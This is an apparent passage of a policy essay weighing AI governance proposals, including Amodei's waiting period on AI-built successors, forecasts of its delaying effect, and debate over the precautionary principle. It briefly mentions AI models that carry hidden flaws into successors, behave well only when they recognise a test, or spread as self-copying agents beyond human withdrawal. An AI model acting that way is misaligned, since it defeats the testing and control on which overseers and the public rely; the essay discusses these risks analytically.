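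For the same reason, nobody could escape a singleton's mistakes. Competition between countries lets people compare policies and leave bad governments, and a singleton would end it. A dictatorship with loyal AI police might last for ever. Bostrom recognised that a singleton could reduce some dangers while increasing others. It would also face an evolutionary problem, since officials and AI systems inside it could compete for influence, and those best at gaining influence might not be those who cared most about the singleton's purpose. The absolute, centralised control that Müller and colleagues demand would have the same problem if it applied everywhere.

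### Slowing the generations

Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 is much more modest. He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules on the overall pace of progress. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, as BNN Bloomberg reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during its 14 days.

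Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that if AI systems could fully design and develop their successors, the risk of losing control over them might increase. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on through the code it writes and the training data it chooses. A waiting period addresses the danger of people dropping out of the process by giving them a chance to examine a model before it builds a successor.

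Testers could learn more if they had more time. If they ran 10,000 independent trials a day without seeing a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 2 in 100,000 after 14 days. After 60 days it could be about 1 in 200,000, roughly a quarter as high. Extra time would help much less if the model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

The wait makes the steps in AI progress less frequent without changing their size. Amodei calls it "a control rod", after the rods that absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor, but those reduce how many neutrons from each splitting atom go on to split others. The wait is more like the small fraction of neutrons that appear some seconds late, which slow the reaction enough for operators to adjust the rods in time. Similarly, a wait is valuable if people use it to apply some other control, and does little by itself.

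A waiting period may not even slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his pacing proposals would not provide that much time. Their figures cover only the wait, but the law he outlines would also let the government or licensed testers block training, which could cause a much longer delay.

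A waiting period between large models would also not affect agents that rewrite their own instructions. If each generation took an hour, they could go through 1,440 in 60 days.

Other critics object to the whole approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for going slower so that work on preventing risks can keep up with AI's growing abilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, and he wants to stop instead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

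In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to that September essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agreed that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. The November proposal would partly address his concern by letting outsiders block a model, but it does not remove the suspicion that a leading company would like rules that suit its position.

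The gap between 60 days and 14 is some evidence for Hendrycks's view that competition limits what even a worried developer will do. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg linked the gap to investors' pressure to release new models. But Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh notes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. If the company has kept its market position a year from now, that will count against Hendrycks's view, though one company's experience can't settle the matter.

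### How much precaution?

Much of the disagreement about remedies is about what people should do when experts cannot agree on the danger. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

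They also argue that, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They think nobody should be confident that there is plenty of time, because AI companies are secretive and AI progress can speed itself up. They find it alarming that their intuition, informed by evolutionary biology, agrees with that of Hendrycks, who came to the problem from AI development.

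Boudry replies that the precautionary principle counts the risks of acting but ignores the risks of not acting. He blames it for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because countries that rejected nuclear power burned fossil fuels instead. He also blames it for blindness that Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to provide vitamin A, could have prevented. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

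These examples are a good argument against the rule that one should always plan for the worst outcome. They are weaker against the Rio Declaration, which asks only for cost-effective measures and so already requires some weighing of costs. They also concern technologies that people could stop using if they proved harmful. A government that can withdraw a vaccine may not be able to withdraw a population of self-copying agents. Boudry allows for this difference by accepting that there may be a place for what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an anti-catastrophe principle, for risks that are both terrible and irreversible.

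He is less willing to take the experts' word that AI is such a risk. He thinks many AI researchers imagine that machines will have the drives of evolved animals because they know too little about biology and psychology. That is a fair objection to some forecasts of doom, but an odd one to raise against Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists. Their agreement with Hendrycks is not strong evidence, though, since they had read his paper and cite it.

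People can weigh the harms and benefits of delaying AI without settling on a probability of doom. About five million people die in the world each month. If AI could eventually prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a month's delay would lead to 50,000 more deaths. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 6 in a million. Someone who takes Hinton's estimates seriously will think that a very low threshold, but someone who shares Boudry's doubts may answer that a month's delay would not reduce the risk at all, and that tiny invented probabilities can be used to justify almost any policy.

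A ban on releasing self-replicating agents is much easier to justify. Hardly anyone needs such an agent to develop a medicine or run a business, so a narrowly written ban would block very little useful work. Boudry and Müller's group can both support it even though they disagree about how near the danger is.
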